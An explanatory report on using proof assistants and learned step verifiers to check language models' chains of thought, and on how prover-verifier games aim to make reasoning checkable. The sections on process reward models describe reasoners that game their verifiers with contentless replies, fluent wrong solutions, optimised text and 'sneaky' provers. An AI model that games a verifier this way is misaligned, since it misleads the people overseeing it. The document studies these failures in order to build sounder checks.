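# Checking chain-of-thought steps with small trusted verifiers

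## Chains of thought, verifiers and the argument for a small trusted checker

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. Models write it mainly because doing so improves their performance on hard problems. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that a person or another model can also read it to look for mistakes or misbehaviour. But the text can mislead a reader who cannot redo the work, because a wrong argument may read as smoothly as a right one.

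Mathematicians can use proofs from sources they do not trust by checking them with a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle. This is software in which people and programs write proofs in a formal language. A small component called the kernel alone decides whether a proof passes, so the program that found the proof does not need to be reliable. Several researchers now hope to check chains of thought the same way.

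The model that writes the chain of thought is the reasoner, and nobody assumes that it is honest or competent. A step is one part of the text that asserts a conclusion on the basis of stated or earlier assumptions. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give a simple one: for real numbers with a > b and b > c, it follows that a > c. A verifier is anything other than the reasoner that accepts or rejects steps. It can be a person, a proof assistant, or a learned verifier, which is itself a trained model and judges steps in ordinary language. (Process reward models, which give each step a score, belong to this last group.)

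A checker is sound if it never accepts a conclusion that does not follow from the premises, and complete if it accepts every correct proof. Soundness matters more here. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a set of checkers for the output of automated logic solvers and aims only for soundness, because rejecting a correct proof reduces coverage but does not certify anything false. A verdict of "not certified" leaves open whether the proof is correct. Soundness alone does not make a checker useful, however, since a checker that rejected every proof would also be sound.

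### Why the reasoner's own word counts for little

The simplest check is to ask the reasoner whether it is sure. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, with a probability for each. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). A solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one about 71% of the time, so the forecasts had some value. But the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for something close to a proof. It reduced the one conjecture it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

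Those were forecasts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question by having 37 models judge finished answers to nine sets of problems. It measures how much more often an answer is right once the verifier has accepted it. If a model solves 60% of problems, and 75% of the answers that pass are correct, the gain is 15 points. Models that checked their own answers produced the smallest gains, and the better a model was at solving problems, the more readily it accepted wrong answers from itself or closely related models. Part of the explanation may be that strong models already check their work while solving (one family did so in 96% of its outputs), so a second check adds little. The models tested were openly available, with up to 72 billion parameters, and are well behind the frontier of late 2026, so the exact figures would probably differ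 for newer models. But greater skill would not obviously remove a model's tendency to accept solutions that resemble its own.

All this assumes that the reasoner is trying to get things right. If training has rewarded it for getting approval, its assurance that its work is correct is not independent evidence. To deal with this, Philipp's system disregards any evidence an AI agent produces about its own work and has a separate agent rerun every test from a clean start.

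Readers also can't expect mistakes to be obvious. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes proofs that read fluently but fail at a few unjustified claims that the rest depends on. The paper reports an audit of eight model-written proofs and traces every failure to what it calls premise smuggling.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

To find out by hand whether 8,051 is prime, someone could try dividing it by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes fail, and the next, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm with one multiplication that 8,051 is not prime, even if they don't trust whoever supplied them.

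The neighbouring number 8,053 is prime, so there is no pair of factors to show. Philipp describes the same asymmetry in security software. A solver can display a route it finds for an attacker, but if it reports that no route exists, there is nothing to inspect. The remedy is a certificate, a record that a simple program can check line by line. For 8,053, the certificate could list the remainders on division by the 24 primes up to 89. Checking that list takes as much arithmetic as making it, so the certificate adds trust but doesn't save work. For logical formulas, Philipp uses certificates in which each line lists the earlier lines that justify it, so the checker can stay small because it never has to search for anything.

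Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most on mathematics and logic puzzles. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, is far quicker than solving one. Verification helped least with factual recall, where confirming an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

The choice of checker also matters. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in solutions to mathematics problems but left the answers correct, for instance by deleting an essential step or arguing in a circle. The 195 people in their study solved 81% of problems and graded 75% of the damaged solutions correctly, and they spent less time grading than solving. Nine language models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but the best of them at grading, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, caught only 83.4% of the damaged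 solutions. The models often worked out the answer for themselves, saw that it matched, and accepted the solution. Fable 5 still beat the human average, although the people graded only the easier problems. The study undermines the idea that a model can be relied on to check an argument about a problem because it can solve that problem. A language model reading prose also lacks the simplicity that gives a kernel its advantage.

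### Three bad arguments about an invoice

A firm requires two signatures on any invoice whose total, including tax, exceeds £10,000. An invoice arrives for £8,500 plus 20% tax. The tax is £1,700 and the total £10,200, so the invoice needs two signatures. A manager asks a language model how many to collect, and the model answers "one". It might argue in any of these ways, the last of which concerns a different invoice:

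- (a) A false calculation. With 20% tax, £8,500 comes to £9,850. That is under £10,000, so one signature is enough.
- (b) A false premise. The £10,000 limit applies to the price before tax. The price is £8,500, so one signature is enough.
- (c) An omission. An invoice for £8,000 plus 20% tax comes to £9,600. That is under £10,000, so one signature is enough. The argument leaves out another clause in the firm's rules, which requires two signatures on every invoice from a new supplier, and this supplier is new.

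The manager can catch (a) with a calculator. A calculator doesn't help with (b), where the reasoning is fine and the manager would have to look up the rule. In (c), the arithmetic is right and the £10,000 rule is correctly applied, so neither check would find anything wrong.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a small trusted checker is as follows. Suppose that:

1. the checker has examined and accepted every step on which the conclusion depends;
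2. each formal statement it accepted is a faithful translation of the corresponding step, with the same meaning, errors included;
3. the premises that the argument uses without proving them are true; and
4. the checker is sound.

Then the conclusion is true, regardless of the reasoner's honesty, skill or aims. The unproved premises are true by (3). The first accepted step follows from them by (4), so it is also true, and the same reasoning applies to each later step down to the last line. Since the formal lines are true, the sentences that the manager reads are also true, by (2).

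The idea is older than language models. Proof-carrying code, which dates from the 1990s, is software that comes with a proof that it is safe to run. *Keel* (2026) notes that this relies on checking a proof being much easier than generating one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) applied the idea to AI safety in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that even an inscrutable system could be required to prove that its proposed actions are safe, and that people could validate those proofs without knowing whether the system was on their side. They write that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. That is true, but it bears only on premise 4. A clever and hostile reasoner could still mislead a reader by proving a true statement that the reader mistakes for a different one.

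The invoice arguments put pressure on the other three premises.

Argument (a) is a hard case for premise 2. Translated faithfully, its first step is the equation 8,500 × 1.2 = 9,850, which any sound checker rejects. The step can pass only if the translation alters it. A translator might correct the figure to 10,200, so that the formal statement is true while the manager still sees £9,850, now marked as approved. Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. They insist that a faithful translation of a false step must also be false. For example, if the text contains an inference from a > b and b > c to c > a, the formal version must contain the same inference.

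Argument (b) casts doubt on premise 3. Its conclusion follows if the limit applies before tax, so a kernel would be right to accept it. But checking that the conclusion follows doesn't show what the firm's rules actually say.

Argument (c) infers more from premise 1 than it supports. The £10,000 rule specifies when an invoice needs two signatures, but not that one is enough in every other case. The argument also needs the claim that no other rule calls for a second signature, which the reasoner never wrote down. If the checker sees only the written sum and the comparison with £10,000, both pass. (Arguments (a) and (b) need the same unwritten claim, but they go wrong before it matters.) In a strict formalisation, the conclusion would not follow until somebody added the missing claim as a premise. The manager could then at least see the claim and discover that it is false.

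None of the three casts doubt on premise 4, which would fail if a defective checker accepted the false sum. Philipp reports soundness defects in three existing proof checkers, but engineers know how to defend this premise better than the others. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, separate the validity of a derivation, which a kernel checks, from whether the formal statement means what the informal question meant. They argue that no machine can finally settle the second. To compare a formal statement with an English one, a machine first needs a formal version of the English, and a person eventually has to judge whether that version is faithful.

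A small checker can still make that person's task much shorter. Kallel and El Louadi measured the formal proofs that OpenAI released with ten mathematical results in August 2026. The proofs totaled 20.6 megabytes, while the statements a person would need to read totaled 55.6 kilobytes, 379 times less. But those statements introduced 218 definitions of their own, and an expert would have to compare each one with its usual meaning.

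The trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an acceptance to mean what people think it means, is therefore larger than the kernel. In *ProofSketcher*, Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh (2026) first limit it to a kernel, a certificate checker and the store of finished proofs. They later add any layer that translates the kernel's tasks for outside solvers, and warn that it is a common source of subtle errors. Translating from English is harder still. The trusted base also includes unproved premises. Khaitan and colleagues had Lean check all nine of their model's solutions, but Lean's mathematical library lacks some of the geometry involved, so a few of the harder proofs take geometric facts as named assumptions. They label these assumptions clearly, but the kernel would accept the proofs whether or not they did.

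### Conclusion, argument and computation

Now suppose the reasoner reaches the right conclusion from a wrong sum. It totals the £8,500 invoice at £10,500 and correctly concludes that two signatures are needed. A program that works from the question alone will find that 8,500 × 1.2 is 10,200, which exceeds 10,000, and the kernel will accept its proof. This certifies the conclusion by showing that it has a valid proof. To check the written argument, a verifier must test whether the reasoner's own steps support the conclusion.

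Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily a Lean proof of a claim can be mistaken for a check of the written argument. They gave GPT-6 Astra the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a "proof" that wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a correct proof using the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, which confirmed the claim but not the argument they had submitted. They found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. At several points the Lean version proves a different estimate from the one in the accompanying paper, sometimes by a different method. The theorem stands, but the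 Lean check does not verify those passages of the paper.

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. Euclid proves that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides by supposing the sides unequal and deriving a contradiction. A program can prove it in a few lines by reflecting the triangle onto itself, and Lean correctly accepts that proof too. To check Euclid's own reasoning, Mao and colleagues split his text into segments with one assertion each and required the formal proof to make the same assertions in the same order. This took much more work, but it revealed at least 52 gaps in the first three books of the *Elements*, including two mistakes in the translated text.

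Most of the extra work is in establishing premise 2, because checking the written argument requires a faithful translation of every step. Certifying only the conclusion requires faithful translations of the final claim and whatever premises the proof uses, and the steps in between can be anything the kernel accepts.

How often flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer depends on the material. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions from three frontier models and found an error in 107 of them, 24 of which still reached the right answer. (The lead author's adjudication decided the label in 16 of those 24.) In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning from supplied documents, 49.5% of the chains of thought with at least one step that the documents did not support still ended correctly, a much higher share. When Yeadon and colleagues told other models the correct answer and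 asked them to look for mistakes, the models caught more of the errors that had led to wrong answers, but there was no sign of improvement on the 24 flawed solutions with right answers.

A certified conclusion is enough for the manager with one invoice to pay, but not for someone who wants to reuse the reasoning on the next invoice or decide whether to give this reasoner's arguments any weight.

Neither check shows whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that it often does not. Models change their answers in response to a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint, and some keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the chain of thought and one that bypasses it.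 In this literature, "faithful" means that the text matches the computation, whereas a faithful translation is one in which the formal statement matches the step. If a note in the prompt told the model that the answer was "two", and the model then wrote a flawless calculation to match, a kernel would correctly accept the calculation, since the invoice does need two signatures. But the text would mislead anyone hoping to learn from it why the model gave that answer.

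## What learned step verifiers detect, and how they fail

A learned verifier reads the steps in the reasoner's own words, so nobody has to translate them and premise 2 is no longer needed. But premise 4 can't be guaranteed, because nobody can prove that a trained model never accepts a bad step. The case for relying on one therefore rests on measured error rates, which depend heavily on where the tested arguments came from.

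The best-known kind of learned step verifier is the process reward model. This is usually a language model with a few billion parameters that reads a question and the solution so far, then scores the latest step between 0 and 1. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers or to reward a reasoning model during training.

### How a verifier learns to score steps

Step verifiers are trained on solutions with a label on each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a model derived from GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. People then marked each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The verifier learned only from steps up to the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

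Because human labelling was expensive, the labellers mostly saw solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The verifier must have misjudged at least one step in each. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested its verifier by having it choose among many solutions to each of 500 problems, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. A verifier that had learned only from final answers did worse, and it fell further behind as the number of solutions grew. The problems are easy by the standards of 2026, but later work kept much of the design. The study was limited in that it never trained the reasoner to get higher scores from the verifier.

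Human labels are too expensive for most developers, so they often estimate them instead. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual method. A model writes several continuations from the step being labeled, and the label is the fraction that reach the known answer. If six out of eight reach it, the label is 0.75.

This measures how promising a step is, not whether it is correct. After the reasoner totalled the £8,500 invoice at £10,500, almost every continuation would correctly conclude that two signatures are needed, so the false sum would get a label close to 1. Such cases are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions with correct final answers. The experts found mistakes in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest olympiad-level set. Zheng,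 Zhang and colleagues add that the labels depend heavily on which model wrote the solutions, so they may not suit steps from a different model.

Lean is a newer source of labels. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write proofs that paired each English step with matching Lean code, without showing it whether Lean accepted the code. English steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect. A second model then tries to discard proofs that failed only because of a mistake in the Lean code. This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human annotators.

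The sorting is imperfect. Another model audited 60 steps from the two most common classes of supposed mathematical error and judged 26 of them correct. A proof assistant helps make the training data, but the finished verifier is a neural network that takes English text as input, so it does not have the soundness of the proof assistant's kernel.

### From step scores to a verdict

To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine each solution's step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, treating the product as the probability that every step was right. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last step's score for verifiers that estimate the chance of eventual success, and the lowest score in the chain for verifiers that look for the first error.

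The rule for combining step scores can decide whether a chain is accepted. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the last score is 0.9, the minimum is 0.2, the product is about 0.15 and the average is about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.7, this chain would pass under the last-score and average rules, even though the verifier rated the third step as probably wrong.

Being strict about every step also means rejecting some sound chains. Suppose a verifier wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and a reader rejects any chain with a flag in it. A sound chain of 20 steps gets through with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the reader rejects 33% of sound chains. At 100 steps, the reader rejects 87%. (This assumes that false alarms are independent. If they cluster in a few chains, the reader rejects fewer.) To reject only 5% of sound 20-step chains, the verifier would need a false-alarm rate of about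 0.26% per step. The easy way to reach that rate is to make the verifier more lenient, but then it also passes more bad steps. A kernel doesn't have this problem, because it raises no false alarms on valid formal steps.

### How accurate verifiers are on ordinary errors

ProcessBench, built by Zheng and colleagues, is the usual benchmark for step verifiers. It has 3,400 model-written solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The verifier must find the earliest mistake or report that there is none. Later steps aren't scored, because it is often unclear whether a step that follows correctly from an earlier error should count as wrong. Three experts had to agree on where the mistake was, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement.

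The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A verifier that gets 90% of the correct solutions right but only 30% of the flawed ones scores 45, and one that accepts every solution scores 0.

The process reward models of 2024 did badly. Two from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, scored 36.4 and 42.1. One that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training as a verifier, scored 87.9. It could work through the solution in writing before it answered, whereas a standard process reward model outputs only a number. Labels estimated from continuations have remained weak. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a verifier trained on them averaged 27.7, compared with 36.6 for one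 trained on an alternative kind of label.

Many newer verifiers therefore write out their reasoning first. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two small verifiers of this kind, using the same method but different labels, and compared them with four commercial models. Besides ProcessBench, they used Hard2Verify, a set of difficult open-ended proofs, and IMO-GradingBench, a set of proofs for International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems. Scores on these two are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on flawed ones, so guessing scores about 50.

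| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model, human labels | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| 4-billion-parameter model, Lean labels | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |

(The commercial models' ProcessBench scores are not directly comparable with o1-mini's, because the instructions were different.)

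ProcessBench scores are no longer a good guide to how well a verifier will handle harder material. The small model with human labels almost matches the best commercial models on ProcessBench, but it is little better than guessing on olympiad proofs. It accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct, so more than 60% of those it accepted were wrong. When it had to pick one proof out of 16, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. The model with Lean labels reached 35.9%, a small gain over random choice.

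The commercial models are much stronger, but the best still has an average error rate of about one in seven on olympiad proofs. Their mistakes may also overlap. On a separate set of 200 proofs with labels from Lean, all four models mislabelled the same 26. Some of Lean's labels for those proofs may be wrong, but where they are right, asking a second model would not have helped.

Verifiers that grade a whole proof show similar weaknesses. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts mark them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and large disagreements count more heavily. Two experts agreed at 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these, the best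 model scored 0.53, the more relevant figure for a reader who does not already have a correct proof. Most of the models' grading errors were on the generous side. With both aids, Gemini 3 Pro overmarked by 1.35 points on average and Kimi K2.5 by 2.24. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too harsh. None of these three is among the strongest models of late 2026.

Model judges can also reward proofs of false statements. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a university algebra problem whose statement was false by mistake. Human graders gave zero to solvers who "proved" it, while model judges rewarded them. On another faulty problem, a solver found the error, and Gemini 3 Pro deducted marks for dismissing what the question had asked. Judges do far better when they know the truth in advance. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asks models to prove statements that later research has refuted, and a judge only has to classify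 how the model reacted. The judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses. The same paper calls checking model-written proofs one of the main bottlenecks in using models for research mathematics.

There are fewer results outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a process reward model for reasoning about software bugs judged steps with 77% accuracy.

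### Why selection changes the odds

All these figures come from arguments that nobody had selected for their ability to pass the verifier being tested. In practice, arguments are often selected this way before they reach the reader.

Suppose a verifier passes 1% of bad arguments. If a reasoner writes 100 bad arguments, and each passes or fails independently, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 attempts it is over 99%. The verifier's error rate on each bad argument is still 1%, but a reader who sees only the argument that passed can't know about the others.

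An accurate verifier can accept many unsound attempts even when the reasoner isn't trying to fool it. If only 10 of 1,000 attempts at a hard problem are sound, a verifier that correctly judges 99% of sound attempts and 99% of unsound ones will accept about ten of each, so about half of the attempts it accepts will be unsound.

Training against a verifier exploits its weaknesses more than repeated sampling does, because rewarding a bad argument makes similar arguments more likely. A flaw that appeared once in 10,000 solutions can become typical of the reasoner's writing. The attempts are no longer independent, and the verifier's average accuracy on solutions from another source becomes a poor guide to its reliability. The more useful measure is the highest score a bad argument can get, among those the reasoner is able to find. A sound checker rejects every false formal statement, no matter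 how many attempts the reasoner makes.

### Training a reasoner against its verifier

Tiwari and colleagues examined how pressure affects three process reward models: the two from Skywork and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Before applying any pressure, they edited existing solutions and recorded how the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter models changed. A good verifier's score should stay the same when a solution is reworded and drop sharply when its logic is broken. The average changes were as follows.

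| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changing the order within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Attaching the solution to another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models ignored rewording, as they should. Their response to broken logic was uneven. Skywork barely reacted to an unfounded assumption, and both often gave good marks to a solution for an entirely different problem. (The paper's discussion describes Skywork as reliable at catching these mismatches and Qwen as largely blind to them, but the averages lean slightly the other way.)

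Text optimised to raise the score of flawed solutions worked on both Skywork models, especially the smaller one, but Qwen 7B resisted it.

They then trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math competition. Its only reward was the verifier's score. In the run with Skywork's smaller model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never rose above 3–4%. In the run with Qwen 7B, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's headline result, a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines the two runs.

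The rise in scores is significant because accuracy stayed low. Low accuracy alone would prove nothing, since a reasoner this small was unlikely to solve AIME problems anyway.

The two runs failed in different ways. With Qwen, the reasoner ended up giving the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reply contains no mistake, so a verifier that looks for the first error finds nothing to penalise. Resistance to optimised text did not protect against this. A proof assistant would not reject the sentence as false either, but it would still require a proof of the answer, which the reply doesn't contain.

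The reasoner trained with Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 when they reworded the trained reasoner's solutions. They attribute this drop of 0.169, which is 43% of the total gain of 0.395, to style, and the remaining 57% to content. But hardly any answers were right, so the verifier must have rewarded much of the mathematics for some reason other than its leading to a solution.

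The paper concludes that current process reward models are "fluency detectors" and not verifiers of reasoning, but its own table doesn't fully support this. Changing the numbers in a question left the solution exactly as fluent, yet Qwen's score fell by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. Qwen also penalised most unfounded assumptions. A pure fluency detector would have done neither. The phrase fits Skywork better than Qwen, but even Skywork evidently compares the solution with the question to some extent. It is fairer to say that these models detect many local inconsistencies, miss others, and can't reliably tell whether the solution is making progress.

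Rewording ordinary solutions changed the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score by 0.02 on average, which suggests that style hardly matters. But rewording the trained reasoner's solutions changed the smaller Skywork model's score by 0.169. Model size may account for some of the difference. A more worrying possible explanation is that the reasoner learned during training to exploit stylistic weaknesses that ordinary solutions rarely trigger, so a test on ordinary solutions would miss them.

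These verifiers are small and perform well below the commercial models in the earlier table, so the experiment does not show how reliable a frontier model would be as the only source of reward. Greater general ability does not guarantee reliability. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that persuasive reasoning can change the verdicts of larger models acting as judges, and that their ordinary accuracy does not predict how well they resist it.

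### Can training close the gaps?

A natural response is to find the verifier's weaknesses and train it on them. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train two 8-billion-parameter models against each other. The generator rewrites a correct step. It gains a point if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, gets nothing if the verifier catches the error, and loses a point if the step is still correct. The verifier gains a point for each right judgement and loses one for each mistake. An automatic comparison with a reference solution determines whether a step is wrong. As the verifier improves, the generator has to find subtler errors. In the paper's examples, it moves from miscounting to errors such as taking a plain average where the problem needs a weighted one. Half of the verifier's training steps are correct, and the rest include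 steps from earlier versions of the generator, so that the verifier doesn't forget how to catch earlier kinds of error.

They then used the verifier to guide other models in solving problems. They report that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with the strongest earlier process reward model, and 5.3 points higher on JEEBench, a set of problems unlike the training data. The improvement is modest either way, but it looks smaller in their main table, where a plain average over the four solvers and five tests gives a gain of about 2.3 points, and the average gain on JEEBench is 3.1.

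Their training experiment bears more directly on Tiwari and colleagues' result. Using the verifier's scores as the reward, they trained a model with 12 billion parameters, and its accuracy on MATH problems rose from 76.8% to 86.8%. Rewarding correct final answers instead raised it to 80.0%. So a reasoner can learn real mathematics from a learned verifier, and collapse is not inevitable. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that adversarial training explains the different outcomes. Here the reasoner was eight times larger and the problems were much easier, so it could realistically get the reward by solving them correctly.

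In the errors that the verifier still missed, the solver used a theorem without checking its conditions. One solution applied a test for alternating series to a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was bad at producing this kind of error, which would mean that the verifier was seldom trained on it. In Lean, by contrast, a complete proof that uses a theorem must also prove that the theorem's conditions hold.

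Shihab and Afrin (2026) searched for weaknesses more systematically in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They edited correct solutions to grade-school problems to make the answers wrong, and counted an edit as a success if it raised the verifier's score. They sorted the edits by type and size into 25 categories and kept the worst case in each.

Qwen 7B was vulnerable mainly when they averaged its step scores, because adding high-scoring steps raises the average. Adding *m* steps with an average score of *u* to a chain of *k* steps with an average of *r* changes the overall average by *m*(*u* − *r*)/(*k* + *m*). In the earlier chain, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, four harmless extra steps at 0.9 lift the average from 0.73 to 0.81, but the minimum stays at 0.2. In their larger run, they found 44 successful edits under averaging, the worst of which raised the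 score by 0.294, and only one under the minimum. Using the minimum doesn't prevent every failure, since a reasoner can rewrite the weak step instead of adding others, or write nothing of substance, as Tiwari and colleagues saw.

Shihab and Afrin then retrained the verifier on the edits that had fooled it and attacked it again on 54 problems it had not trained on. Retraining reduced the share of these problems with a successful attack from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the run. The verifier also got better at ranking correct solutions above flawed ones. But the gain from the strongest attack fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. All the successful attacks in this experiment were of one type, so it is unknown whether retraining would help against other types.

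The same gap between the typical case and the worst case can occur beyond their data. They prove that the fraction of categories repaired does not, by itself, limit the severity of the worst one remaining. In a simulation with 576 categories, repairing 96% of them still left an attack with 62% of the original maximum severity. A random error would probably fall in a repaired category, but training pressure pushes a reasoner toward the unrepaired ones.

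A worst-case guarantee needs more information. Shihab and Afrin show that no attack can gain more than ε + *Lr*, where ε is the most that any tested attack still gains, *r* is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and *L* is the fastest rate at which the gain can change with distance. Their rough estimates for Qwen gave a bound of 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48, which offers no reassurance because it is well above the 0.294 gained by the worst attack they had found. The bound improved only when they assumed tests in all 25 categories. Even then it would cover only differences between categories, and two edits in the same category can have quite different meanings. Applying the formula to English arguments in general would require a measure of distance that covers everything a reasoner might write.

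## Training a reasoner to write arguments a weaker verifier can check

The verifiers in the previous section had to judge whatever a reasoner wrote. Developers can also train the reasoner to write arguments that a weaker model can check, and train the weaker model alongside it. They do this with a prover-verifier game, in which the untrusted reasoner is the prover and its task is to convince the weaker model, the verifier.

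### The original game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. The prover sends it one message and is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. Their incentives therefore align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

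In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a 10 × 10 image of red and blue squares contained a blue plus sign. It could look at only part of the image, so it depended on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the location that looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and answered "no".

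A verifier in this game is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is "no". Soundness here is only about whether the verifier gets the answer right, whereas a kernel's soundness is about whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

The outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. If the prover goes first, the verifier then learns the best way to read its messages. Any message that reveals the correct answer helps the verifier answer "no" when it should, which lowers the prover's reward. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information, and the verifier can only guess. If the verifier goes first, it can commit to accepting only what it can confirm, and the prover's best response is to send a real proof whenever one exists.

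Anil and colleagues prove that in the verifier-first game, the equilibria (where neither player can gain by changing its strategy) are exactly the complete and sound strategies, assuming such strategies are available to the players. The verifier must also commit before it sees the problem, since otherwise it could commit to the right answer. If both players choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores every message and a prover that gains nothing by sending a useful one.

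High accuracy during training would not prove that the verifier had learned to check anything, because it might only have learned to recognise how the prover writes when arguing for a wrong answer. To test this, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also optimised individual messages directly to fool it. On the plus-sign task, the verifier's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) was 1.0 against the trained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover scored zero. This is a proper worst-case test, but the task is far simpler than judging a written argument, and the optimisation may have missed false proofs that the verifier would accept.

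### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models at OpenAI. The prover and verifier came from the GPT-4 family, and the task was grade-school mathematics with known answers. One model played both prover roles, with a different prompt for each. It earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role.

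In each round, the verifier trained first. It started from its original state and learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using an equal mix of both from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover, also reset to its original state, then trained against the new verifier. Only the solutions carried over between rounds, so the verifier's training data included tricks that had worked in the previous round.

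The reward rule compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1. The average is 2, so the scores relative to the average are 3, 1, −1 and −3. If the top solution is wrong and the second is right, the helpful role gets a reward of −3 for the top solution and 1 for the second. The sneaky role gets 3 and −1. Any solution that scores below average gets −1 in either role, even if it is correct, so the rule doesn't reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scores poorly.

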